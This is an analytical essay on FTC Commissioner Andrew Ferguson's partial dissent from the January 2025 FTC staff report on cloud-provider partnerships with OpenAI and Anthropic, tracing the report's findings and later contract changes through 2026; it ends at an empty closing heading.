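# Commissioner Ferguson's Statement on the FTC's January 2025 AI Partnerships Report

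## The study, the report and the vote

On 17 January 2025 the United States Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a report by its technology staff on three partnerships between large technology companies and artificial intelligence developers: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. All five commissioners voted to let the staff publish it. Andrew N. Ferguson, a Republican commissioner, explained his vote in the two-page *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), a standard title when a commissioner agrees with only part of a Commission action. He supported publication but objected to the chapter on possible effects on competition. He became the agency's chairman on 20 January.

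### The power to ask and the power to publish

The FTC is a federal agency that describes its two missions as protecting competition and protecting consumers. It enforces antitrust law and Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair methods of competition and unfair or deceptive practices.

It can also study markets. Under Section 6(b) of the same Act, reprinted in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the Commission can order companies to file reports or written answers to specific questions about their organisation, business, conduct, practices, management and relations with other companies. It may require the answers under oath. Banks and a few other kinds of firm are exempt. According to the FTC's overview of its powers (2025), a company may petition the Commission to limit or quash the order, and the Commission may ask a court to enforce it. A company that still does not answer after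 a notice of default and a thirty-day grace period owes a penalty for each further day.

The FTC's AI inquiry was a 6(b) study. Unlike a subpoena, which the agency issues as part of an investigation of a particular matter, a 6(b) study needs no specific law-enforcement purpose, so the agency can use it to learn how an industry works without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing.

Section 6(f) lets the FTC publish the parts of the information whose release is in the public interest, and send Congress reports recommending new laws. The FTC has no authority to publish trade secrets or confidential commercial and financial information. This limit explains much of what makes the AI report odd to read.

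### From the orders to the report

In January 2024 the FTC announced orders to Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The vote was 3-0. Both Republican seats were empty at the time, and Inside Privacy's *FTC Returns to Bipartisan Commission with Confirmation of Two New Republican Commissioners* names the three sitting members, all Democrats: Chair Lina Khan and commissioners Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. Ferguson took his seat in April 2024, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Back to Its Full Five Commissioners*, and Melissa Holyoak took the other Republican seat. Neither had a vote on whether to open the study, which companies to include or what to ask them.

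The FTC ordered the companies to provide five kinds of material. The first two were the agreements, with documents on the strategic reasons for them, and information on their practical consequences, such as decisions about product releases and rights of oversight. The other three were analyses of the deals' effect on competition, information on competition for the inputs that AI needs, and whatever the companies had given to other governments looking into the same matters.

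The companies had 45 days to respond, though they kept submitting material through September 2024. Staff had chosen these three partnerships because press reports showed they were the largest of their type, and had asked few questions to save time. Amazon announced a second $4 billion investment in Anthropic in November 2024, after the companies' submissions had ended, so staff could cover it only from public sources. Britain's competition authority had meanwhile opened and closed merger inquiries into both of Anthropic's partnerships.

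The result was the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). Its first three sections contain a summary, the background and a primer on the layers of technology behind AI products, from chips to applications. Section 4 describes the terms of the partnerships.

### The money, out and back

The partnerships exist largely because training an advanced AI model takes enormous computing power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that he expected the cost to reach $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. AI developers get much of their computing power from cloud providers, companies that rent it out over the internet. The three largest are Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Each also builds its own AI models and designs its own AI chips, which outsiders can use only through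 that company's cloud. In these partnerships, the cloud provider is its partner's investor and supplier, and often its competitor.

FTC staff compiled the publicly reported sums as of January 2025:

| Partnership | Investment by the cloud provider | Cloud spending promised by the AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft-OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" (no figure public) |
| Amazon-Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any commitment after the second $4 billion investment |
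| Google-Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

These numbers come from press reports and company announcements, not from the confidential documents. The Microsoft figure combines $13 billion from the company's own securities filing with a further $750 million that newspapers reported. The Google figure is a maximum because it includes a promise of "up to" $2 billion. The three investments total $24.3 billion, though the FTC technology staff's blog post on the day of publication said only that they were over $20 billion.

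The right-hand column shows what staff meant by "circular spending". Amazon first invested $4 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to spending at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud. Amazon could expect to receive at least as much in revenue as it had first invested, while keeping its shares in Anthropic. The known commitment is half of Amazon's full $8 billion investment, but it excludes whatever Anthropic promised in the second round. For Google, the promised spending exceeds the reported investment.

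Amazon has to build and run the machines that Anthropic rents, so the revenue is not all profit, but the arrangement reduces the provider's possible loss. One cloud provider, which the report does not name, reasoned in an internal document that if its partner defaulted, it could resell the computing capacity or use it in-house. Staff concluded that a provider in such a deal is, to a significant extent, investing by supplying computing.

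The study added evidence that press coverage could not. Its documents suggest that, for more than one company, the investment and the cloud contract formed one bargain. One provider's list of strategic reasons for its partnership began with the opportunity for a large cloud commitment. This was disputed, and at least one of the companies had said publicly that the investment and the contract were separate and that different teams had made the two decisions.

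### The other terms

Staff relied mostly on public reporting for information about ownership. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic. Staff knew of no public disclosure of what kind of stake Microsoft has in OpenAI, though press reports said the profit Microsoft could receive was capped at $92 billion. Providers also receive a share of the revenue from their partners' models, reportedly including the partners' direct sales to programmers. Some of the companies had considered that the provider might one day buy its partner outright, but documents from others showed less enthusiasm for the idea.

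Consultation rights varied between partnerships. In at least one, the provider's executives can advise the developer, and at least one provider receives advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer seat on OpenAI's board until 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. Staff cautioned that the companies had used such rights to differing extents.

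Exclusivity took several forms. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019, the two companies reaffirmed the arrangement in 2023, and staff described it as still in force when the report appeared. At least one other kind of clause required the developer to keep the models on its partner's cloud as current and capable as those it sold directly. Under such a clause a developer cannot release a new model through its own service first, or attract direct customers with a substantially better version.

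In return, the AI developers got discounts on computing, some of them significantly larger than certain advertised discounts. For comparison, Google publicly offered about 56% off some AI chips to customers who committed for three years. The study did not include the prices that other big customers negotiate in private, so it does not show whether the partners got better terms than other buyers of their size would.

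Technology and information also moved between the partners. Multiple partnerships gave the cloud providers access to core technology such as models, training methods or source code, sometimes with rights to test or commercialise it. One provider saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. At least one planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's. In at least one partnership, engineers from one company worked inside the other, and one company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. At least one provider could see how many customers its partner had, and one followed weekly revenue trends. Another wrote that the partnership offered a "multi-year crystal ball" into future AI infrastructure needs.

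The developers also received engineering support from the providers, and at least one sought, or planned to seek, training data from its partner's products. Anthropic works with Amazon's chip designers on future generations of the Trainium AI chip. Providers offer the developers' models to their cloud customers and build them into their own products, as Microsoft did in its office software and search engine.

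The phrase "at least one" recurs throughout Section 4 because staff could not publish confidential information. They aggregated or anonymised the companies' submissions and blacked out passages, sometimes most of a quotation. Many footnotes say little more than "Respondent Document Submission". Where the report names a company, the fact was usually already public. A reader can therefore learn that a parity clause exists but not whose contract contains it. Staff also warned that a given term may not apply to all three partnerships, so the list is a composite and does not describe any single agreement, such as Google's with Anthropic.

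### The vote of 17 January 2025

Ferguson dissented from Section 5 of the report, "Areas to Watch", which discusses how the partnerships' terms could affect competition, but he voted to issue the report. The FTC recorded a 5-0 decision "to allow staff to issue the report", so the commissioners permitted publication without adopting the contents. The title page carries a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily those of the Commission or any commissioner, and that the report does not assess whether anyone broke the law. Ferguson's vote therefore did not endorse Section 5, but he still chose to put his objection on record.

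Ferguson and Holyoak joined each other's statements. In her *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025), Holyoak also supported the report in part and dissented from Section 5. She suggested that the FTC might later examine whether contracts between such companies contain terms that restrict free speech.

A partial dissent like this changes very little formally. The FTC published the report with Section 5 intact, and the three Democrats could still have carried the vote if both Republicans had opposed publication. The report also had no legal effect for a dissent to limit, since a staff report imposes no duties on the companies it describes. In practice, the two statements showed Congress and the companies which part of the report two commissioners did not support.

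That information mattered more than usual in January 2025. Donald Trump, then president-elect, had named Ferguson as the next FTC chairman on 10 December 2024, and WSGR Data Advisor's *Shaping Consumer Protection* pointed out that a sitting commissioner needed no further Senate approval for the post. Trump formally designated him on 20 January, according to the FTC's announcement. Ferguson was therefore still in the minority when he wrote his statement, but he knew that he would lead the agency within days and that any follow-up to the report would fall largely to him.

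The change of administration had already strained relations inside the Commission. On 16 January, Holyoak wrote in the *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025) that more than thirty matters had been put to a vote since the start of the month, including three reports from continuing 6(b) studies. She called it improper for an outgoing majority to push such work through, and doubted that commissioners had had time to consider it all. Both Republicans nonetheless voted for the AI report the next day, and Ferguson did not complain about its timing in his statement.

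Ferguson argued that AI could bring economic growth and might also be the most serious challenge yet to the dominance of the big technology companies. He therefore thought the Commission should neither rush to regulate AI nor let those companies control their challengers. He approved publication because Congress, state officials and the public deserve to understand how the three partnerships work, and because the company documents added to what was already public. He dissented from Section 5 because a study that lasted less than a year and covered only three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry's future. He advised readers to skip it or to read it "with tremendous skepticism".

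## Restraint in regulating AI and vigilance toward Big Tech

In the opening paragraph of his January 2025 statement, Ferguson set out a general position on AI that rests on four premises:

1. AI could bring innovation, economic growth and higher productivity for American workers.
2. AI may be the most serious challenge to the big technology companies since they became dominant.
3. Rushing to regulate AI could stifle it, or drive its development to countries hostile to the United States.
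4. The big companies could take control of AI developers to blunt the competitive threat.

From these he drew his call for a "careful and prudent balance" between restraint in regulating AI and vigilance over competition.

All four premises are about what could happen, and a two-page statement has little room for evidence. Ferguson cited two of his own longer statements, both from September 2024, on AI's promise and the danger of regulating it early. He cited no source for his warning that incumbents might take control of AI developers.

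### The social media statement

The earlier statement concerns an FTC report on social media and video streaming services, which the agency published on 19 September 2024 after a study of nearly four years. In a section on AI, staff warned that automated systems can make mistaken or discriminatory decisions that even the engineers who built them struggle to explain, and called for comprehensive federal legislation.

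Ferguson disagreed, mainly because he thought existing law already covered the problem. Contract, tort and civil rights law protect consumers, as do statutes on credit reporting and equal access to credit. He argued that it should usually make no difference whether a person or software made the unlawful decision. Congress and the states could pass new laws if the old ones proved inadequate, but FTC staff had not identified any inadequacy.

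This is a reasonable demand of anyone proposing a new law, but it does not fully meet the staff's concern. Ferguson relied on the ban on intentional discrimination, and a rejected applicant will find it hard to prove intent when nobody can explain the software's decision.

Ferguson also argued that comprehensive rules would be foolish at such an early stage, because neither the people building AI nor those who wanted to regulate it really understood it. Some researchers believed they were close to artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that match or exceed the power and breadth of human reasoning. If they were right, Ferguson thought it critical that the work happen in the United States. He accepted that comprehensive legislation might eventually be appropriate. Until then, he thought the FTC should enforce existing law against illegal conduct in the same way whether or not the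 conduct involved AI.

Uncertainty is a good reason to avoid detailed rules that may soon be out of date, but it also weakens confident predictions about what rules would do. Ferguson made such a prediction when he wrote that a "knee-jerk" response "will only squelch innovation", entrench the big technology companies and push AI developers abroad. He gave no example of an AI company that had moved for this reason. By January 2025 he had softened the claim, writing only that regulation "could" have such effects.

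The point about entrenchment matters most for the later statement, although it appears there only in a footnote. If regulation helps large companies because they can afford to comply and newcomers cannot, holding back from regulation also protects competition, and Ferguson's two instructions to the FTC would support each other. But the strength of this argument depends on the rule. A licensing scheme with high fixed costs would fall hardest on small companies, while a duty that applied only to the largest developers might not affect them at all.

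Ferguson already supported antitrust enforcement. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, had argued that market dominance lets a few executives decide whose views people see online. Ferguson agreed that weak competition contributes to online censorship and that this justified aggressive use of the antitrust laws. But he doubted that antitrust enforcement would be enough, because two or three times as many executives under the same political and social pressures might make the same decisions.

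### The Rytr case

The other statement Ferguson cited came six days later, when the FTC announced a settlement with Rytr, a company that sold access to more than forty AI writing tools. One tool drafted customer reviews from a few keywords or a product name. Subscribers to the $29-a-month plan could generate unlimited reviews.

The FTC alleged that Rytr's tool filled its reviews with specific details unrelated to what the user had typed, so that a user who posted one would almost certainly deceive readers. Its deception charge was that Rytr had given other people the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive, not that Rytr had made false statements itself. Rytr settled by promising not to offer a similar tool again.

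Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that courts and the FTC had traditionally confined this kind of liability to two situations. In one, a company supplies something inherently deceptive or with no lawful purpose, such as clothing falsely labelled as wool or boards made for illegal lotteries. In the other, a company writes misleading marketing material that someone else repeats to consumers, as in pyramid schemes. An honest customer could use Rytr's tool to draft an accurate review, so Ferguson thought the FTC had to show that Rytr knew, or had reason to know, that customers would use it to deceive. Without that requirement, he wrote, the makers of pencils, printers and word processors would be breaking the law too.

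The pencil comparison is too generous to Rytr, since a pencil does not make up details about a product. Ferguson's stronger point was that the FTC's complaint did not identify a single published review generated by the tool. He said he might have supported the case if the tool had no significant legitimate use, but he thought it was obviously useful for giving people a first draft to correct.

He turned to AI policy only after making this legal argument. He called the FTC's move into AI regulation premature and said that Congress had not given the agency power to regulate AI, only to stop unfair and deceptive practices. He warned that punishing a company for a product that helps people write could threaten free speech. On the same day, however, he supported a case against DoNotPay for deceiving customers about what its AI service could do. His two votes imply fairly clearly that he thinks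 the FTC may punish an AI company for its own deception but should not make it liable for whatever an unknown customer might do.

Ferguson's dissent in the Rytr case helps explain his restraint toward AI products. Because Rytr was a small software company and its case did not involve investments or cloud contracts, the dissent does not help decide how the FTC should treat Microsoft's stake in OpenAI.

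### Why publish a report at all

Ferguson voted to publish the AI partnerships report because it would add to public understanding and contained new detail from company documents. A commissioner who worried mainly about government interference might have voted to keep it private.

Ferguson also thought readers would benefit from the report's primer on the layers of the "AI technology stack". The primer is useful for his argument too, because a company that works at several layers can both supply and compete with the same AI developer.

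Publishing this kind of information is an easy way for the agency to be vigilant. It gives lawmakers and enforcers facts they can act on and forbids nothing, provided that the agency does not use a report to tell companies how to behave. One of Ferguson's complaints about the social media report was that it did this.

Holyoak took much the same position in her companion statement. She quoted Ferguson's Rytr dissent, which praised America's tolerance for new industries, and argued that the FTC should act cautiously because its enforcement decisions change how companies behave. Studying a market allowed the agency to learn about it before acting. She supported publishing this report, though in July 2024 she had opposed publishing one on pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that administer prescription drug insurance. She said the report left no doubt that Google, Amazon and Microsoft play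 a significant part in shaping AI, and that it described the partnerships in more detail than was previously available. She added that some of what staff described might resemble how other markets work.

Her statement mainly adds a concern about speech to Ferguson's. Companies can use generative AI in content moderation without users knowing, she wrote, and some cloud companies had shown they were willing to censor particular viewpoints. Some cloud providers and AI developers had also made commitments to the Biden administration about how they would develop or use AI. For these reasons, she suggested that the FTC look at contracts between such companies, including any design requirements. She did not point to a clause in any of the three partnerships that restricts speech.

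Ferguson had expressed a related worry in September 2024, when he argued that corporate AI safety and ethics teams had put political bias into products instead of removing it. He cited Google's Gemini image generator, which had produced pictures of racially diverse popes and Nazi soldiers. Google apologised and suspended some of the generator's functions. Ferguson left this subject out of his own January statement, but he joined Holyoak's.

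### Challengers that rent from the incumbents

The idea that AI threatens Big Tech's dominance is a forecast, and Ferguson offered no figures or examples to support it. The partnerships give some reason to doubt it, because OpenAI and Anthropic were paying the companies they were supposed to challenge. If Anthropic wins a customer from Google's AI model, Google loses a sale but may still earn money from Anthropic's computing bill, and its shares in Anthropic may become more valuable.

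Later events also suggest that AI can strengthen an incumbent. Feiner (2026), in *Microsoft could be the next Big Tech antitrust target*, reported that growth in cloud computing had helped push Microsoft's valuation to historic highs, and that the company's investments had prepared it for AI's enormous computing needs. The challengers may still succeed, since a company can depend on a supplier and still take the supplier's customers. Anthropic also had two cloud partners, which gave it more bargaining power than one would have.

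This dependence partly weakens Ferguson's case for restraint. Amazon, Google and Microsoft build AI models too, so leaving AI unregulated helps them as well as their rivals. The hope that AI will unsettle Big Tech is therefore a weaker reason to leave AI unregulated, but Ferguson's arguments about economic growth and keeping development in the United States are unaffected. The dependence also strengthens his case for vigilance, because a company that relies on a competitor for computing power and capital is easier for that competitor to control.

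The word "balance" also makes the two tasks sound more opposed than they are. The kind of AI regulation Ferguson objected to involves special rules for how companies build or use the technology, and such rules can reach every developer. Antitrust law already applies to nearly every industry, and the FTC enforces it against particular companies for particular conduct. The agency could make no rules for AI models and still investigate whether a cloud provider had used an investment to weaken a rival.

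If the FTC blocked a cloud provider's investment in an AI developer, it might preserve the developer's independence but leave it unable to afford its next model. Ferguson did not address this conflict. His warning is also fairly narrow, covering incumbents that control AI developers "in order to" blunt a threat. American merger law focuses mainly on a deal's likely effect on competition, so an investment could be unlawful even if the investor had no such plan.

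### What he did as chairman

As chairman, Ferguson treated Rytr consistently with his dissent. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against the company, which had banned it from offering a review-writing tool. His restraint still left room for scrutiny of AI companies. Under him, the FTC has also demanded information from them about consumer safety, and *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks* (Deutscher, 2026) described a further inquiry in September 2026.

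The best evidence of Ferguson's vigilance is an investigation of Microsoft that he inherited. Khan approved a formal demand for information in late 2024, after FTC staff had spent more than a year interviewing Microsoft's competitors and business partners. Nylen, Sisco and Bass (2025), in *Trump's FTC moves ahead with broad Microsoft antitrust probe*, reported in March that staff were still meeting companies and gathering information under him, and that he had called investigating the technology sector his highest priority. The demand covered material from 2016 onward, including what Microsoft spent on training AI models and its difficulty finding enough computing power for its customers.

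About a third of the questions concerned AI. The FTC was examining whether Microsoft had cut its own AI projects after investing in OpenAI, which could have removed a competitor from the market, and whether the companies had structured their deal as a partnership to avoid a merger investigation. The second issue is close to the danger in Ferguson's statement, that an incumbent could gain influence over a challenger without the scrutiny a purchase would bring. The first is a different kind of harm, because an incumbent can stop competing with a challenger that remains fully independent.

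The investigation grew in early 2026. According to Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026), the FTC sent formal demands to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors. It asked whether Microsoft makes Windows and Office harder to run on other companies' clouds, and how Microsoft bundles AI and security software into those products. These questions have more to do with Microsoft's older software business than with OpenAI. The answers could still help AI developers, because customers who get an AI assistant with Office may have little reason to buy a competing one.

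When Feiner reported further details of the demands later in 2026, the FTC had not brought a case, and Microsoft said that it was cooperating and that its practices promoted competition. William Kovacic, a former FTC chair, told her that such information gathering usually comes fairly early in an investigation. By then the agency had only two commissioners, both Republicans, who could close the matter quietly, with no minority commissioner to object in public as Ferguson had done in January 2025. The investigation shows that Ferguson was willing to keep looking at Microsoft, but not yet that he would sue over an AI partnership.

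In September 2026 Ferguson expressed suspicion of the AI companies themselves. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for a deliberate slowdown in AI development and an antitrust exemption so that competitors could coordinate it, warning that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet in as little as six months. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Ferguson responded at Georgetown University the following week, saying that companies that wanted both new regulations and an antitrust exemption were asking for barriers that would "insulate their incumbency from challenge". He did not name Anthropic, described this as his personal opinion and said that President Trump would set federal AI policy. The companies took their request to Congress and federal regulators, and Law360 titled its article on the administration's reaction *Trump Admin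 Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Ferguson's reasoning was the same as in 2024, when he warned that regulation would entrench incumbents. But he had previously presented AI developers as challengers that Big Tech might try to control, and he was now describing AI companies as established businesses that might use regulation against newer ones. If he is right, the FTC has to watch Anthropic and OpenAI as well as the cloud providers that fund them.

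His remarks also do not answer Amodei's main argument. A company may be unwilling to slow down alone if it expects its competitors to carry on, and antitrust law can stop them from agreeing to slow down together. The companies' self-interest is a good reason to examine the terms of any exemption closely, especially who could join the agreement and whether newcomers could still enter the market, but it does not settle whether the danger is real.

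## His dissent from the report's section on possible effects

Ferguson thought the FTC should have left out only one section of the report, Section 5, "Areas to Watch". In that section, FTC staff discussed how the three partnerships could help protect cloud providers from competition. Ferguson also warned that large technology companies might take control of AI developers for that purpose.

### What staff thought might go wrong

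Staff's first concern was access to computing power. Amazon, for example, supplies it to Anthropic, to Anthropic's competitors and to its own AI teams. Because Amazon owns part of Anthropic, it might have a reason to offer those competitors less. The contracts could also require a large developer to stay on one cloud. Other cloud companies would then lose a customer that could have paid for their expansion, and smaller developers may have fewer places to rent from.

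FTC staff had good evidence that computing was scarce. One provider wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of computing but could not commit to long contracts. Another internal document contained a complaint that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of the AI chips, which encouraged hoarding. But chips were scarce almost everywhere, as Microsoft and Amazon told investors in 2024. A shortage would leave start-ups waiting even if no cloud provider owned a share in any developer. Nothing staff published shows that a provider turned a start-up away to favour its partner. Staff also wrote that they did not know whether the first provider's ability to serve start-ups had changed since 2023.

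Staff similarly worried that skilled engineers might end up concentrated in a few companies. They cited Microsoft's deal with Inflection, Google's with Character.AI and Amazon's with Adept, after which the start-ups' chief executives took senior jobs at the larger companies. None of these deals is among the three partnerships in the study, so they are weak evidence about those partnerships' effects.

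The partnerships could also raise switching costs, meaning the money, time and technical work a developer needs to move to another cloud. Contracts raise these costs when they commit a developer to spending a fixed sum with one provider or to using no other. A developer that leaves Amazon or Google also has to give up that company's AI chips and rewrite some software to run on another type of chip. A provider has less reason to offer good terms to a customer that cannot easily leave.

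The remaining concern was that a provider building a competing model could use what it learns from its partner to copy what works or to decide which products to develop. One company in the study described a risk of cloud providers "cloning" their partners' research. Staff also found that at least one provider tracks how much customers use its own models compared with other companies' models on its platform, and uses this data in business decisions. But a provider gets that usage data from running the platform, whether or not it invests in any of those companies.

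### Ferguson's argument

Ferguson argued that such a quick and narrow study could not support broad conclusions about the AI industry, or even about the three partnerships. He pointed out that staff had hedged throughout Section 5 and had written that analyzing the partnerships' impact on competition was beyond the report's scope. He concluded that the Commission should not have published speculation about the future.

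He conceded that a quick, narrow study may have been the right choice, because AI was changing so fast that a slower report could have become outdated. He objected to what staff wrote based on the study, but did not say they had designed it badly.

He was right about the study's limits. The FTC published the report 51 weeks after announcing its orders on 25 January 2024, whereas its social media study had taken nearly four years. The study's narrow scope is a more important limit than its speed. The orders went only to companies inside the partnerships, which could explain what they had agreed and why. Staff did not use the orders to question start-ups that might have struggled to get computing power, or cloud companies outside the deals.

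This is a serious gap for claims about the whole industry, but it matters less for claims about the partnerships, because staff had the contracts. A clause that stops a developer from using another cloud restricts that developer, whatever the rest of the market looks like. But Ferguson was right that the study could not show whether the restriction harms competition.

The last step in his argument is weak. Even if staff could not draw conclusions about competition, that does not mean they should have published nothing about it, and Section 5 contains very few conclusions. Staff wrote that a provider "might consider" limiting access to computing, and that whether this would be a problem depended on factors such as the available substitutes. Ferguson took this hedging as an admission that the section lacked support, but it is also the normal way to tell readers that a question is open.

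His concession makes this step harder to defend. A fast, limited study is a good way to identify what an agency should look at next, though not to settle whether a partnership harms competition. Ferguson wanted the FTC to be a "vigilant competition watchman", and a list of areas to watch seems useful for that.

### Findings, hypotheses and predictions

"Speculation" is too broad a word for the contents of Section 5. A finding is something the evidence shows, such as the provider's 2023 note that it could not serve some start-ups. A hypothesis is a claim that an investigator could check, such as that a provider gives other developers less computing after investing in one of them. The FTC could test this by comparing how the provider allocated its chips before and after the investment. A prediction is a claim about what will happen, and a one-year study of five companies is a poor basis for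 one.

Most of Section 5 consists of hypotheses and the facts that prompted them. Staff came closest to overreaching on lock-in, where a customer finds it too costly to leave. They wrote that the contract terms together could turn AI developers into long-term customers, and that if developers felt they had few alternatives, any benefits of the partnerships "do not eliminate concerns" about lock-in. Staff had measured neither the benefits nor the harms, yet this comes close to weighing one against the other.

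A reader who follows Ferguson's advice to skip Section 5 will also miss its findings. Section 4, which he accepted, also contains inferences. Staff wrote there that cloud providers "appear to be using the partnerships" to get access to technical talent, and that consultation rights may let providers influence developers. The FTC could have met much of his objection by moving Section 5's documentary evidence into Section 4 and cutting the passages about what providers might do.

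Ferguson was less strict about Holyoak's statement, which he joined, than about Section 5 of the report. Holyoak had "no doubt" about the three cloud providers' influence on AI. That view is hardly controversial, but it is a conclusion about the industry drawn from the same three partnerships, and she stated it more firmly than staff stated almost anything in Section 5.

### How others read the report

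A better defence of Ferguson's position is that people tend to drop a report's hedges when they describe it, and this began on the day of publication. In the FTC's press release, Khan said the report showed how Big Tech's deals "can create lock-in", keep important resources from start-ups and expose sensitive information. Elsewhere, the press release describes these as "potential" implications. "Can" is still a claim about possibility, but someone who read only Khan's quotation could reasonably think staff had found cases of lock-in.

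Critics of the FTC made the opposite mistake. In *FTC Investigates AI Collusion*, a commentary for the Lexington Institute, an American think tank, Steidler argued that the agency had investigated harm to AI competition and "found nothing". He cited the staff's statement that the report was not a formal legal or economic analysis, but this undercuts his conclusion, because staff who did not test for harm could not have shown that there was none. He also pointed to Google's plan to reach 500 million users with its Gemini chatbot and to the $178 billion of venture funding for American companies in 2024. These are signs of competition between AI products, but they are weak evidence of whether a new developer could rent computing on fair terms.

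*FTC Report on the Artificial Intelligence Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement* (2025), by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, noted that the staff's caveats limited the FTC report's value as a basis for enforcement, but still called it a strong indicator of how the agencies would view competition concerns in AI. The firm expected Ferguson's FTC to look closely at what the report described, despite his dissent, because he and Holyoak were both critical of Big Tech.

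### Switching costs before and after the report

Switching costs are the easiest of the three areas to check against later events, because companies announce many of their cloud deals.

For contractual evidence, staff cited Microsoft's position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and Anthropic's promise in September 2023 to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years. Their main technical example was OpenAI's move to Microsoft's cloud, Azure, which the companies announced in July 2019. In December 2020, a programmer changed some of OpenAI's public code and labelled the change "move to azure". Staff thought this suggested that OpenAI was still migrating 17 months after the announcement. This evidence is thin, because the code was for GPT-2, a 2019 model, and the change could have been a task left over from the main migration.

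Microsoft loosened the exclusivity four days after the FTC published the report. Microsoft (2025) announced that it would have only a right of first refusal on new computing capacity, so OpenAI could go elsewhere if Microsoft chose not to supply it. Microsoft also let OpenAI build its own capacity, mainly for research and training. According to GeekWire, this allowed OpenAI to work with Oracle and others on Stargate, a $500 billion AI infrastructure project.

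More changes followed, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) counted at least three revisions between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They affected both who could supply OpenAI with computing and where OpenAI could offer its API, the interface through which other companies build its models into their software:

| Date | Who could supply OpenAI's computing | Where OpenAI could offer its API |
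|---|---|---|
| Before 21 January 2025 | Microsoft | Azure |
| From 21 January 2025 | Microsoft, or others for new capacity if Microsoft declined | Azure |
| From 28 October 2025 | Any provider | Azure, except for US national security customers |
| From 27 April 2026 | Any provider, with Microsoft as the "primary" one | Any cloud, though products normally reach Azure first |

In the October 2025 deal, OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services (OpenAI, 2025). Six days later, it announced a $38 billion commitment to Amazon's cloud (OpenAI, 2025). In February 2026, OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to that commitment, as index.vn reported, and Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI said Amazon would invest $15 billion first and the rest when certain conditions were met. Amazon said OpenAI would use two gigawatts of capacity based on Trainium,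 Amazon's own AI chip.

OpenAI (2026) announced that the April 2026 revision let it serve all its products on any cloud and made Microsoft's licence to its technology non-exclusive. In October OpenAI said its models were coming to Google Cloud (also reported by Fried, 2026, in *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud*). By November it was selling through the online marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Oracle, according to Haranas (2026) in *OpenAI’s AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy To Drive ‘Scale’*. Selling a model through a cloud is a smaller step than training one there, so the Google announcement is better evidence about OpenAI's access to customers than about where it gets its computing.

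Anthropic already used both Amazon and Google when the report came out. In November 2025, it announced that it had committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, which also agreed to invest in it (Anthropic, 2025). In April 2026, Amazon announced that Anthropic would spend more than $100 billion on its cloud technology over ten years. That averages more than $10 billion a year, compared with $0.8 billion a year under the 2023 contract.

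These deals count against the strongest lock-in claim, that a developer that signs with one cloud can never use another. The technical barriers also look less severe for companies of this size. Anthropic said it spreads its work across a range of chips, and OpenAI agreed to use Trainium after years on Azure. Both evidently thought the extra computing was worth adapting their software.

But both developers added providers without leaving their original partners. OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement for each change, and the January and October 2025 deals both came with large new commitments to Azure. OpenAI also still has to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a total cap. These terms fit the staff's hypothesis that contracts can make a provider expensive to leave, but they don't prove it, because a company growing as fast as OpenAI might have bought the extra capacity anyway.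 Index.vn also reported that OpenAI's revenue chief complained in an April 2026 memo that the Microsoft partnership limited the company's reach among business customers. If that is right, the restrictions were still reducing OpenAI's sales more than a year after the report.

Some of the new deals also contain features that staff had pointed out in the old ones. Amazon's investment in OpenAI and Microsoft's in Anthropic both came with cloud spending, and Amazon became the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's product for managing teams of AI agents. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported from Anthropic's stock-market filing that the company had promised at least $475 billion in future cloud purchases. It owed $389.9 billion of this to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, and it would have to pay much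 of the total no matter how little its customers used its models.

Anthropic also depends on its providers for sales. Amazon and Google handled 47% of its sales in 2025 and 48% in the first nine months of 2026, according to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026). If Anthropic broke with either company, it could lose access to customers as well as computing. Its large commitments and sales through partners mean that leaving would hurt it far more than it would have in 2023. They do not prove that Anthropic is staying against its will, since its revenue has also grown very quickly.

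Later events cannot show what would have happened under different contracts. Without exclusivity, OpenAI might have used other clouds years earlier, or Microsoft might have invested less and left OpenAI with less computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic are also unusually valuable customers, and a smaller developer that signed the same terms might have nothing to offer a provider in return for changing them.

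Ferguson's scepticism about forecasts holds up fairly well. Within a week, an announcement disproved any reading of Section 5 as a prediction that OpenAI would remain confined to Azure. It also made part of Section 4 out of date, because staff had described the exclusivity there as current. Switching costs were nonetheless a good issue to follow, since Microsoft and OpenAI spent the next fifteen months renegotiating the terms that staff had highlighted.

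### What a full analysis would need

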